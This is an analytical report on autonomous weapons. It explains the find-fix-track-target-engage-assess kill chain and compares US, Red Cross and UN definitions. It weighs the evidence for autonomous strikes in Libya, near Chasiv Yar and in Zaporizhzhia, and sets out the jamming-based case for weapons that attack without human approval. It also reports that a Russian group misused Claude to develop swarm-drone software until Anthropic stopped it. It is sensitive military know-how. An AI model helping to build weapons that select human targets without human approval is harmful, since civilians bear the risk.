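# Weapons that complete the kill chain with little or no human involvement

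## What a kill chain is and when a weapon completes it alone

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which armed forces find a target, attack it and check the result. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack a target without further human action once a person has switched it on. Such weapons have existed for decades, and armed forces have mostly used them against missiles, radars and submarines. With cheap drones and better image recognition, they could now attack a wider range of targets, including vehicles and people. Since 2014, governments have discussed limits on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

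Much of the trouble in that discussion comes from the word "autonomous," which can refer to different parts of an attack. A drone may fly itself to a place a person chose, follow a truck a person pointed out on a screen, or find and destroy a truck that nobody on its own side has seen. Going through an attack step by step helps tell these cases apart.

### The six steps

The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* uses "kill chain" as the colloquial name for a six-step procedure: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Staffs use it for targets that turn up during an operation and were not on the day's plan. The Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual for all the US services, lists the inputs and required outputs of each step.

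Finding begins with a detection, such as a radar return or a shape on video. Somebody must judge whether it deserves a closer look, and commanders guide that judgment beforehand by deciding what to search for and where. Under the joint manual, staff may treat the detection as a potential target, pass it to slower planning, keep watching it, discard it, or add it to the no-strike list.

In the fix step, the staff identify the object, locate it accurately enough for a weapon to hit it, and estimate how long it will stay exposed. In the track step, they keep sensors on it. They decide little at this stage except which sensor to take off other work, but if they lose track of the object, they have to fix it again and perhaps find it again.

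The decision to attack is made in the step called "target". Staff check the object against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property, choose a weapon, and get approval from someone with the authority to give it. This can be the longest of the six steps. In the "engage" step, an operator must receive and understand the order, then carry out the attack. The joint manual requires identification to continue throughout the engagement, in case something changes that would alter the decision. In the "assess" step, staff work out whether the weapon hit, what damage it did and whether to strike again.

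In real attacks, staffs run steps of the kill chain in parallel to save time, and a single armed aircraft that spots a possible target can carry out most of the chain itself, with a much shorter approval. Putting the whole chain on one machine is therefore an old practice. Machines differ in how much of the chain a person performs and how long before the explosion the person does it.

### One attack, four arrangements

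In an invented case, a truck-mounted rocket launcher fires on a town and then drives into a strip of woodland beside a farm track. A brigade sends one armed drone to destroy it. During the attack, a farmer drives a tractor up the track and stops next to the launcher. The table shows who performs each step under four arrangements.

| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Terminal guidance | Supervised autonomous weapon | Weapon searching alone |
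|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person, on video | Person, on video | Weapon | Weapon |
| Fix | Person | Person | Weapon | Weapon |
| Track | Person | Person, then weapon | Weapon | Weapon |
| Target | Person approves this launcher | Person approves this launcher | Person approves a type of target, an area and a time limit before launch; weapon picks the launcher | Person approves a type of target, an area and a time limit before launch; weapon picks the launcher |
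| Engage | Person steers to impact | Weapon steers to impact | Weapon attacks; person can stop it | Weapon attacks |
| Assess | Person | Person, with another sensor | Person, with another sensor | Person, if another sensor is near |

The pilot of the remotely piloted drone sees the tractor arrive and can turn away at the last second. People make every decision in the chain, and the pilot makes the final one while looking at the target. This depends on a radio link, and the attack fails if the enemy jams it.

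Terminal guidance is the usual way to counter jamming. The pilot finds the launcher, an officer approves the attack, and the pilot marks the launcher on the screen. The drone then steers itself over the last stretch, even if the link fails. A person has still chosen this specific launcher, but if the link is down and the tractor arrives after the drone has taken over, nobody can call off the attack.

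With the supervised autonomous weapon, the officer decides before the launch to allow attacks on any rocket launcher in this woodland for the next thirty minutes. The drone searches, and starts to attack when its camera detects something that matches its description of a launcher. A supervisor gets a picture and has, say, ten seconds to stop the attack before it goes ahead. The farmer's life depends on whether the tractor is in the picture and whether a tired supervisor notices it in time.

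The weapon that searches alone starts from the same instructions, but no person sees anything until the attack is over. It may hit the launcher that fired on the town, a different launcher that the brigade did not know about, or a timber lorry with a similar outline. Whether the tractor makes any difference depends on what the weapon's designers built in, perhaps years earlier.

Specialists describe these arrangements by the person's position relative to a decision loop. A human is in the loop if a person must approve each attack before it happens, as with the piloted drone and terminal guidance. A human is on the loop if the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop if nobody approves the attack after activation and nobody can stop it.

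US policy does not forbid this last arrangement, though people often assume it does. The policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify where in the chain that judgment must be exercised. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who then worked on defences against drones at the Pentagon, said that policy required a person to authorise an engagement at some point. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, corrects him, stating that the policy contains no such requirement.

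### Three definitions, and a bomb that divides them

That policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which contains the best-known definition in the field. A weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons that operators can override. The 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported when it came out, used the phrase "human operator". Dropping "human" did not change the meaning, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The directive may change again, because a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

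The directive contrasts autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which are supposed to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group means a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, not a model of tank.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the Geneva Conventions, judges whether a weapon is autonomous by its "critical functions", meaning the selection and attack of targets. Its 2021 position describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, a general description such as the shape of a vehicle or the heat of an engine. The person who launched the weapon therefore does not choose the particular target or the exact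 time and place of the strike.

A group of governmental experts under the CCW has worked on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a November 2026 paper by the technology ethicists Björn Lundgren and Nathan Wood, quotes the definition's 2026 wording. That wording covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" where the result is loss of life and there is no "intervention by a human being operating the system".

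The three definitions sound nearly alike, but they can classify the same weapon differently. The CBU-105, which US forces used in Iraq in 2003, is an air-dropped dispenser that guides itself over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small submunitions. Each one uses laser and infrared sensors to pick out an armoured vehicle and attack it, without a person deciding which vehicle it hits. Depending on the height of release, the submunitions can cover up to 15 acres. Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, classifies the weapon as semi-autonomous in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), in line with US policy, because a person selected the group. Under the Red Cross wording it looks autonomous, since each submunition selects and strikes its vehicle on sensor data alone. The UN wording seems to cover it too, because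 armoured vehicles normally have crews, unless choosing the group counts as the human intervention. The classification therefore depends on whether a person must choose each vehicle or only the group.

Lundgren and Wood point out that the common definition covers even landmines, but the Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive.

Their paper's main complaint is that the US and Red Cross approach, which they call the "standard view", is too broad and groups too many unlike things together. Read literally, they argue, the definition would include combat dogs and chatbots that spread propaganda, though these are hard to take seriously as problems for a treaty. Their more ordinary examples are more convincing. A rule that fits a missile interceptor may be a bad rule for a drone that hunts vehicles, and the standard view does not separate the two.

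Lundgren and Wood like the narrower definitions even less. Britain's Ministry of Defence used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a bar high enough for the ministry to say it had no autonomous weapons and wanted none. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood reply that nobody could lawfully field such a weapon, because nobody could test it properly, so accepting the definition already means accepting the case for a ban. This reply seems to me to assume that the definition requires more than it does. A change of internal state can be as small as a switch from searching to tracking, and Taddeo and Blanchard treat the ability to rewrite the rules of behaviour as optional.

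Lundgren and Wood instead offer a base definition to which users add terms for their own purposes. The base definition covers machine-based weapons that, when they work properly, can identify, select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input". The added terms specify which steps of the kill chain the weapon performs by itself, whether it attacks people or objects, whether it moves, and whether it belongs to a swarm. This approach would be useful to anyone drafting a rule against one class of weapon, but it does not help with the CBU-105, because the base definition still relies on the word "select" and leaves open how specific a human selection must be.

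### Why selection matters more than flying or steering

Under the US directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may by itself detect, track and identify potential targets, draw an operator's attention to them, rank the ones already selected, time the shot and home in. The only decision that must stay with the operator is which individual target or specific group to select.

An autopilot harms nobody by flying a drone to a search area. Automated steering in the final seconds contributes more directly to the violence, but the machine is carrying out a person's choice, usually more accurately than a person could. Work recalls that half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from the aim point, while guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less. Few critics of autonomous weapons want to give up that accuracy.

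An error in selection can make a perfectly accurate weapon destroy a school bus, whereas a weapon whose terminal guidance fails misses something that a person had judged to be a lawful target, though it may well kill someone nearby. The legal questions also concern selection, because whether an object is military and whether the likely civilian harm is excessive depend on the particular object and place. A person who has approved "rocket launchers in the wood" has answered these questions for a category, based on a forecast of what the wood will contain. Work, who favours these weapons, accepts that the risk of striking friendly forces or civilians is higher when the weapon selects its own targets.

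Selection spans parts of two of the six steps. The directive defines it as identifying an individual target or specific group for engagement, which includes the identification made in the fix step and the approval given in the target step. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the national security law journal Just Security, describes a case where this definition is hard to apply. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it with a commander's approval. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones may then search for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the human choice has become very close to "any tank around here", which the directive does not accept as a specific target group. The Pentagon has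 not said how closely connected the targets in such a group must be.

The two American categories use different tests, and plenty of hardware could meet both. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets by itself, and semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out the entire mission with an operator on the loop. Its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must nevertheless approve each attack. Just Security notes that a potentially autonomous weapon is therefore reportedly operated as a semi-autonomous one. A change of settings or orders could reverse that without visibly changing the aircraft. To address this problem, the directive treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous for the purpose of determining who must approve its design.

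### Phalanx, Harpy and the narrow target

Weapons have selected their own targets for decades. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun used on US Navy warships since 1980, shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they hit. In its automatic mode it searches, detects, tracks, fires and checks the result without anyone approving the shot. Sailors turn the mode on and can turn it off, so they are on the loop. Work describes the same arrangement for two larger air defence systems of the 1980s, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both have an automatic mode for raids too large for operators to handle, and both can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

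Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the early 1990s, is an offensive weapon. It flies over an area, detects the emissions of enemy radars and dives into the source. Whoever launches it need not know which radar it will hit, or whether it will find one. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, but the qualifier could be dropped, because the definition requires only that a weapon itself select and engage targets after activation, and Harpy does.

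Neither weapon caused anything like the present argument when it entered service, partly because of its target profile. Phalanx fires at small, fast objects on course for the ship, and very little in civilian life fits that description. Harpy responds to a particular type of radio signal, which is far more distinctive than the outline of a truck. Both attack equipment rather than people, although a radar may well have a crew. Each also had a narrow setting, the air close around a warship for Phalanx and an enemy's air defences in wartime for Harpy. Phalanx also had no real alternative, because an incoming missile leaves too little time for a person to approve each shot.

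Whether Phalanx meets the UN definition depends on how literally the definition is read. A missile has no crew, so a gun that shoots only at missiles should fall outside a definition that requires loss of life. But Lundgren and Wood note that debris from an intercepted target can fall on a populated area, and a literal reading would cover a system "capable of" killing in that way.

According to Work, US forces let autonomous weapons attack only classes of target in an approved library, and search only a set area for a set time. CAPTOR, a torpedo moored in deep water from 1979, easily met these conditions. It ignored surface ships and listened for submarines. Friendly submarine crews knew where it lay, and no civilian traffic passes at that depth. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small munition for hunting mobile missile launchers on land, also had an approved library and could search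 some 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders feared it would hit the wrong thing, especially as the search area and time grew. A data link to an operator would have helped, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something to attack.

Work offers this record as proof of American caution, and as a former senior official he has an interest in that reading. The cancelled munition supports it, but also suggests that the early weapons were acceptable at least as much because of where they operated as because of how they were designed. A target profile describes what a sensor can register. Harpy's shows that a radar is transmitting but not who is standing next to it, which mattered less over an air defence site than it would over a town. The hypothetical launcher in the wood, with lorries and tractors nearby, is much closer to the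 cancelled weapon's situation than to CAPTOR's. Reports of autonomous attacks in recent wars, from Libya to Ukraine, mostly concern surroundings like these.

### Software that proposes targets

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for people but does not attack anything itself. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such software to the 1970s, when it ran on elaborate decision trees. Current versions use machine learning to recognise vehicles in images, sift intercepted messages and propose courses of action. They do much of the finding and fixing in the kill chain, and they prepare the approval in the target step.

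The best-known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military uses in all its regional commands, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). American forces relied on a range of AI tools to manage data in the strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, and hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions". CNN added that the law makes commanders responsible for those decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain AI may be used.

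Under the definitions above, Hegseth's statement can be accurate and still leave much unsettled. If a person approves each target, no autonomous weapon is involved, no matter how much of the earlier work software did. The US directive applies only to weapons, so software that only recommends targets does not need the tests and approvals required for an autonomous weapon. The dangers also differ. When a weapon searches alone, nobody looks at the target before the strike. A person using decision-support software does look, but may have little time and may trust the recommendation too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

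In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system and revising the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon accordingly. Targeting software would then fall under the same policy as the drone that receives its output. The category would also become very large, because a map display at headquarters and a munition in the air would count as parts of one weapon. Someone would still have to determine which part selected the target.

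## What is known of autonomous attacks in war

A witness to a drone strike cannot tell whether a pilot picked the target a few seconds earlier, an officer picked it the day before, or the drone picked it on its own. Only the orders, the software and the radio link would show the difference, and armed forces seldom let outsiders see them. Investigators therefore rely on wreckage, radio signals or their absence, and what the people involved choose to disclose.

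Three cases dominate the public discussion: one in Libya in 2020, one near the Ukrainian town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, and one in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Each has a different gap in its evidence.

### Kargu-2 drones in Libya, 2020

The earliest account comes from the United Nations panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya (2021). In the country's civil war, the Government of National Accord in Tripoli was fighting the forces of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar. Haftar had the advantage in the air until Turkey sent the government frigates, air defences, drones and military advisers. In March 2020 the government's forces went on the offensive, and Haftar's units retreated.

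Two sentences about that retreat made the panel's report famous. The panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter of about seven kilograms that dives onto its target and explodes. In May 2021 newspapers turned the passage into a story about a drone that hunted down a person without orders.

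The panel had claimed less than that. The "or" in its first sentence leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted aircraft carried out any particular attack. The second sentence describes the weapons' programming, not what any of them did on a given day. The passage names no date, place or victim. The "significant casualties" the panel mentioned were losses among Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems.

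The missing data link is also weak evidence of autonomy, because terminal guidance works without a link too, and soldiers have long called weapons that use it "fire and forget". The panel's case for autonomy therefore rests on the word "find", and the passage gives no grounds for it. A footnote lists the sources for this part of the report: confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank publications, the panel's own analysis, and social media commentary. A reader cannot tell which of these, if any, described a drone searching for its own target. Promotional videos by STM, the manufacturer, show an operator selecting the target and the drone performing only the final dive. The videos weaken the panel's claim but don't refute it, because an advertisement may leave out a capability.

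There is better evidence that the drones were in Libya. In a table, the panel listed the Kargu-2 among the arms that Turkey had transferred in breach of the embargo, and dated the identification to 27 May 2020. The same table lists Harpy, an Israeli munition that attacks radars, which the panel had identified seven weeks earlier. This entry attracted much less attention, but Harpy certainly selects its own targets. If the panel identified it correctly, an autonomous weapon reached Libya, regardless of whether the Kargu-2 could also select its own targets. The panel's account of the offensive does not mention anyone using Harpy.

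### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, 2024

The Ukrainian case has an unambiguous claim from a named source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a former professional gamer and games entrepreneur who now makes drones. He spoke to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and the magazine published his claim on 10 June 2026. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises it as a test, two years earlier, of drones set to destroy anything in a given area.

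According to Kokhanovskyy, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and switched them into what he called Terminator mode, in which they searched for targets and attacked them. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all." He added that nobody could see any video. Pilots later flew other drones over the area to look at the result and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

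If this is accurate, the human was out of the loop by any definition. In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, a blog post on the New Scientist report, Smith writes that the only decision left to a person is to let the drones attack anything they recognise inside a box on the map. Smith points out that commanders can justify this more easily on an emptied stretch of front, where they can assume that anyone moving is hostile, than in a city. The attack depended heavily on that assumption. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, which makes no exception for a medic or for a resident who stayed behind.

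The whole story comes from one man, Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), an article by Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI. Ukraine's official position is that it fields no systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. Kokhanovskyy's statement that "we know everything will be dead" could be a sales pitch. But he was contradicting his government's stated policy at its own event, which a supplier would normally have good reason to avoid. Other officials at the event said that decision-makers were discussing with defence companies how to loosen the rules, so the disclosure may also have suited those who wanted them loosened.

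Even if Kokhanovskyy's account of the launch is accurate, the claim that the drones killed anyone is an inference, because nobody watched them strike. Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, so other weapons could have caused the deaths and burnt the trucks that a reconnaissance flight found there. The reported result also does not account for most of the ten drones. Several may have hit the same truck, some may have hit nothing, and one may have hit something that the later flights missed. Mako notes that weapons without a data link leave no operator logs or video feeds to examine. An attack that is autonomous because the weapon has no data link therefore leaves little evidence that it was autonomous.

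Other writers made the story sound more certain as they repeated it. An AI-generated entry in an OECD incident database, *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test*, calls it the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat, although nobody had confirmed it. By November, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) had presented it as established fact in arguing for a treaty. In that version, "a couple of soldiers" became "at least two combatants" and the ten drones became a "swarm", a word Mako also uses. In the remarks that Tom's Hardware quotes, Kokhanovskyy does not say that the drones communicated with one another, and his description would fit ten drones searching separately just as well.

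One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that drones fight better with people in the loop, presumably reasoning that Ukraine would otherwise have repeated it. But Ukraine's own rules would also explain why the test was not repeated, and without a count of hits and misses, outsiders can't tell how well the drones did.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, 2026

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. An explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August, The New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone that killed them. Its report relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news site Meduza.

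The drone was a Molniya, a small fixed-wing aircraft. According to those investigators, its operators programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station and pick the exact target itself near the end of the flight. The Insider, another independent Russian outlet, reports that its developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building close to the station and exploded nearby, without reaching the tanks.

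The investigators found video cameras on the drone but no antenna through which an operator could have communicated with it. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Together these findings make it very probable that nobody was steering the drone or watching its video. The main alternative is that an operator controlled it through a fibre-optic cable, which some pilots in this war use because it emits no radio signal. But a cable needs a spool, and neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions one.

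Investigators also found a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American chip company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs. It said it does not sell the part in Russia but cannot trace what resellers do with it. The find drew much attention but proves little about who chose the target. According to Smith, Ukrainian firms put Jetson computers into drones that strike targets a person has selected. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence reported the same module in a new Russian cruise missile.

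The computer's data matters much more. Ukrainian officials said it was unencrypted, so experts could read it. They found terrain images that the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. The code is the only finding that bears directly on target selection, and the public has only the Ukrainian experts' description of it.

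Officials showed The New York Times the wreckage of two Molniyas, and its reporters photographed the computer in each. According to Meduza, the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the newspaper's article. The public case for that drone's autonomy therefore depends partly on its resemblance to others. This resemblance is reasonable evidence, because Ukraine had found the same combination of camera, computer and missing antenna before 6 July, and says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. But almost all the evidence comes through officials of Ukraine, which is a party to the war.

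Even if all of it is correct, it is debatable whether the drone selected its target in the sense that the definitions require. A person had chosen this petrol station. If the drone could attack only the tanks there, it was choosing where to hit a target that people had already selected, and the Pentagon might well class it as semi-autonomous. If it would have dived on any propane tank it recognised along the way, it was indisputably an autonomous weapon. Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports which of these the code allowed. The case differs from ordinary terminal guidance because no pilot saw the station on a screen before the final approach, and nobody on the Russian side could tell who was standing there.

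According to The Insider, the three people died because the drone flew badly. It did not mistake them for a propane tank, and a conventional missile that strayed off course could have killed them in the same way. Because the drone was autonomous, no one had the chance to notice the building or the people and turn it away. It is doubtful that a Russian pilot would have done so, since people had chosen a petrol station in a city as the target.

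Later reports mostly repeat the same evidence. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 25, 2026* (2026), a daily bulletin from an American think tank, cited the previous day's New York Times in reporting that Russia had begun "limited deployment" of fully autonomous fixed-wing strike drones. It also said that the drone hit the petrol station, whereas The Insider reported that it exploded nearby. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) cited experts who said these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, more cautiously called it the first documented instance in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system had caused civilian deaths. Her claim does not rule out earlier cases that were undocumented, killed soldiers or involved other countries'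 drones.

### A Russian swarm project that used Claude

Less than three weeks after The New York Times article, the American AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group in Russia had used its AI model, Claude, to work on software for attack drones. The disclosure appeared in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on misuse it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The report described six cases of weapons development, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

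The drone project's developers wanted a swarm of small drones that would choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). Nothing that Anthropic or the Ukrainian investigators have published connects the project to the Zaporizhzhia weapon, and the details differ. The project concerned FPV drones, which pilots usually fly through video goggles, whereas the drone in Zaporizhzhia was a fixed-wing Molniya. The developers used a location in the Donetsk region for their demonstrations. They began in mid-May 2026, a month in which Ukraine says Russia was already testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia.

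Anthropic concluded that the developers were a small group of freelancers who took civilian and military contracts. They claimed to have money from the Russian defence ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. The Insider describes software and simulations but no attack, so the episode does not add a fourth case of use. It is good evidence that people in Russia want a weapon of this kind, and that a few freelancers thought they could build one.

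### What most drones in Ukraine do

The weapons in these cases are exceptions even in the war that produced two of them. According to Meduza, both armies had until now used machine vision at scale only in the last stage of an attack, to lock onto a target after an operator had chosen it. Meduza does not quantify "at scale". Smith describes the navigation and terminal guidance that Ukrainian firms already supply, which let drones hold their course under jamming, match the camera image to a target that a person has selected, and complete the attack without continuous control.

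News reports often blur the difference between terminal guidance and a machine choosing its own target. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a Belarusian site's digest of reporting from January 2026, describes a front where more and more drones are "independently targeting and attacking", with no person involved "at the final stage". The last phrase describes terminal guidance, but a hurried reader will miss it and notice only "independently". Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), from the same month, reports that both sides are fielding drones that can increasingly "fly, hunt, and strike with little human control" and sometimes complete the last seconds alone. "Hunt" suggests more than terminal guidance, but "little human control" still means that people have some control. Mako writes that drones flying without a constant live link have become fairly common in Ukraine, which is another reason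 not to treat a missing link as proof that a machine chose the target.

Drones that coordinate with one another are similarly hard to describe. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukraine was regularly attacking with small groups of drones running software from Swarmer, a local company. Analysts called this the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat, according to the Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Day 1,288*. The software lets the drones decide which one strikes first. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* describes a night mission in which three drones flew towards a Russian position and decided among themselves when to attack it. Such software gives drones real control over the order and timing of an attack, but they are not selecting the target as long as a person has picked the position.

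Ukraine's rules are less clear than its practice. Mako writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of target interception. Taken literally, that would ban the terminal guidance its forces use every day. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, which fits the evidence much better. This narrower ban would also allow a drone to select an empty vehicle by itself.

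Ukraine is testing weapons that go beyond terminal guidance. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that its armed forces are trying out AI systems that select targets independently in Russian-annexed Crimea. Meduza, which reports the remark, adds that no deaths from those attacks have come to light. Fedorov's statement is stronger evidence that Ukraine lets machines choose targets than anything from Chasiv Yar, because he used to run the ministry responsible. It fits the official line only if testing a weapon does not count as fielding it. That distinction matters to officials, but a test against real targets can still kill people.

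Smith argues that the step from terminal guidance to autonomous attack inside a set area is now "more a doctrinal decision than an engineering breakthrough". The computers are cheap, and Ukraine's defence ministry has more than two million hours of drone footage for training software. The argument is convincing for a drone that attacks targets in an area where everything is hostile, but much less so for one in a city. Smith says the hardest technical problem is telling a soldier from a medic, or a military truck from a civilian one, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia could not even get past a building. Ukraine also has a motive for restraint that Russia lacks, because mistakes by its drones would mostly kill Ukrainians. But Russia's larger forces and heavy jamming push Kyiv towards autonomous attack.

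### Comparing the evidence

The table separates the claims that accounts of each case tend to run together.

| | Libya, 2020 | Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | UN panel, partly from confidential sources | One drone maker | Ukrainian officials and experts, through The New York Times |
| Was the weapon there? | Yes; the panel identified the Kargu-2 | Only on the drone maker's word | Yes; investigators examined wreckage |
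| Could anyone have stopped it? | Unknown; the panel says only that it needed no link | No, on the drone maker's word | Very probably not; no antenna and no radio signals |
| Did it choose its own target? | The panel implies it, without showing evidence | Yes, on the drone maker's word | Perhaps only a tank at a station that people had chosen |
| Did it kill anyone? | The panel names nobody | About two soldiers, by inference | Three civilians, whose names are public |

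Zaporizhzhia has by far the strongest evidence, with named victims, physical remains and a manufacturer's confirmation of one component. The weapon there also had the least choice of target, because people had picked the station. The Chasiv Yar test would be the clearest example of a weapon choosing whom to kill, but almost nothing about it can be checked. The panel that reported on Libya is more credible for being an official body with no product to sell, but the evidence for Libya is still the weakest of the three because the panel did not describe any identifiable autonomous attack.

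None of the three cases offers good evidence that a machine chose freely among human targets. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because both armies are reportedly testing weapons that choose their own targets, such weapons leave few records, and the people who launch them have reasons to keep quiet. Ukraine could remove some of the uncertainty fairly easily by letting independent specialists examine the code it has from the Russian drones. This would show whether a Molniya attacks only at the place its operators chose or wherever it recognises a tank.

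## The case for letting a weapon finish the attack alone

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that people have already decided whom to kill when they launch the weapon, and that waiting for a second approval can lose a battle. They rarely argue that machines should make that decision. In the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine officer who studies future warfare, calls it unethical to send citizens to war without the weapons to win it. He limits his case to large wars against capable armies. In the long American campaigns to hunt individuals with drones, analysts had days or weeks to study each target, and Hammes thinks it was right to refuse autonomous weapons there and still would be. The philosopher Erich Riesen claims less. In the Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), he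 argues only that governments should not ban these weapons, at least not yet.

### Jamming

If a person must approve an attack over a radio link, an enemy can prevent the attack by cutting the link. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compares the operator's signal to a song from a loudspeaker. His unit can play something louder, or something so similar that the listener can't make out the words. It can also imitate the operator and send the drone false commands. Hammes sees full autonomy as the logical end of this contest, because an autonomous drone needs neither a pilot's signal nor satellite navigation.

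Manufacturers make the same case. BAE Systems, which makes guided weapons, says on its website that weapons must be able to carry out their missions "with limited in-flight communication". This is a sales argument, but the soldiers' accounts confirm that the problem is real.

Soldiers and reporters mostly describe a narrower solution than the one Hammes wants. In August 2026, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment said that drones can now complete a mission after jamming cuts the link (24 Канал, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026). *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a Norwegian report on the same trend, found that pilots still fly the drones to the target by hand and that software steers only the last stretch. It describes full autonomy as perhaps technically possible but hardly desirable for the military.

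Some drones called autonomous do not choose their targets. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence technology adviser, says jamming over Kyiv stops Shahed attack drones that rely on radio or GPS but not autonomous ones (UNITED24 Media, *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*). Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia's Geran drones can navigate despite jamming by comparing the ground with stored pictures. A drone that navigates this way can still be flying to a place that a person chose.

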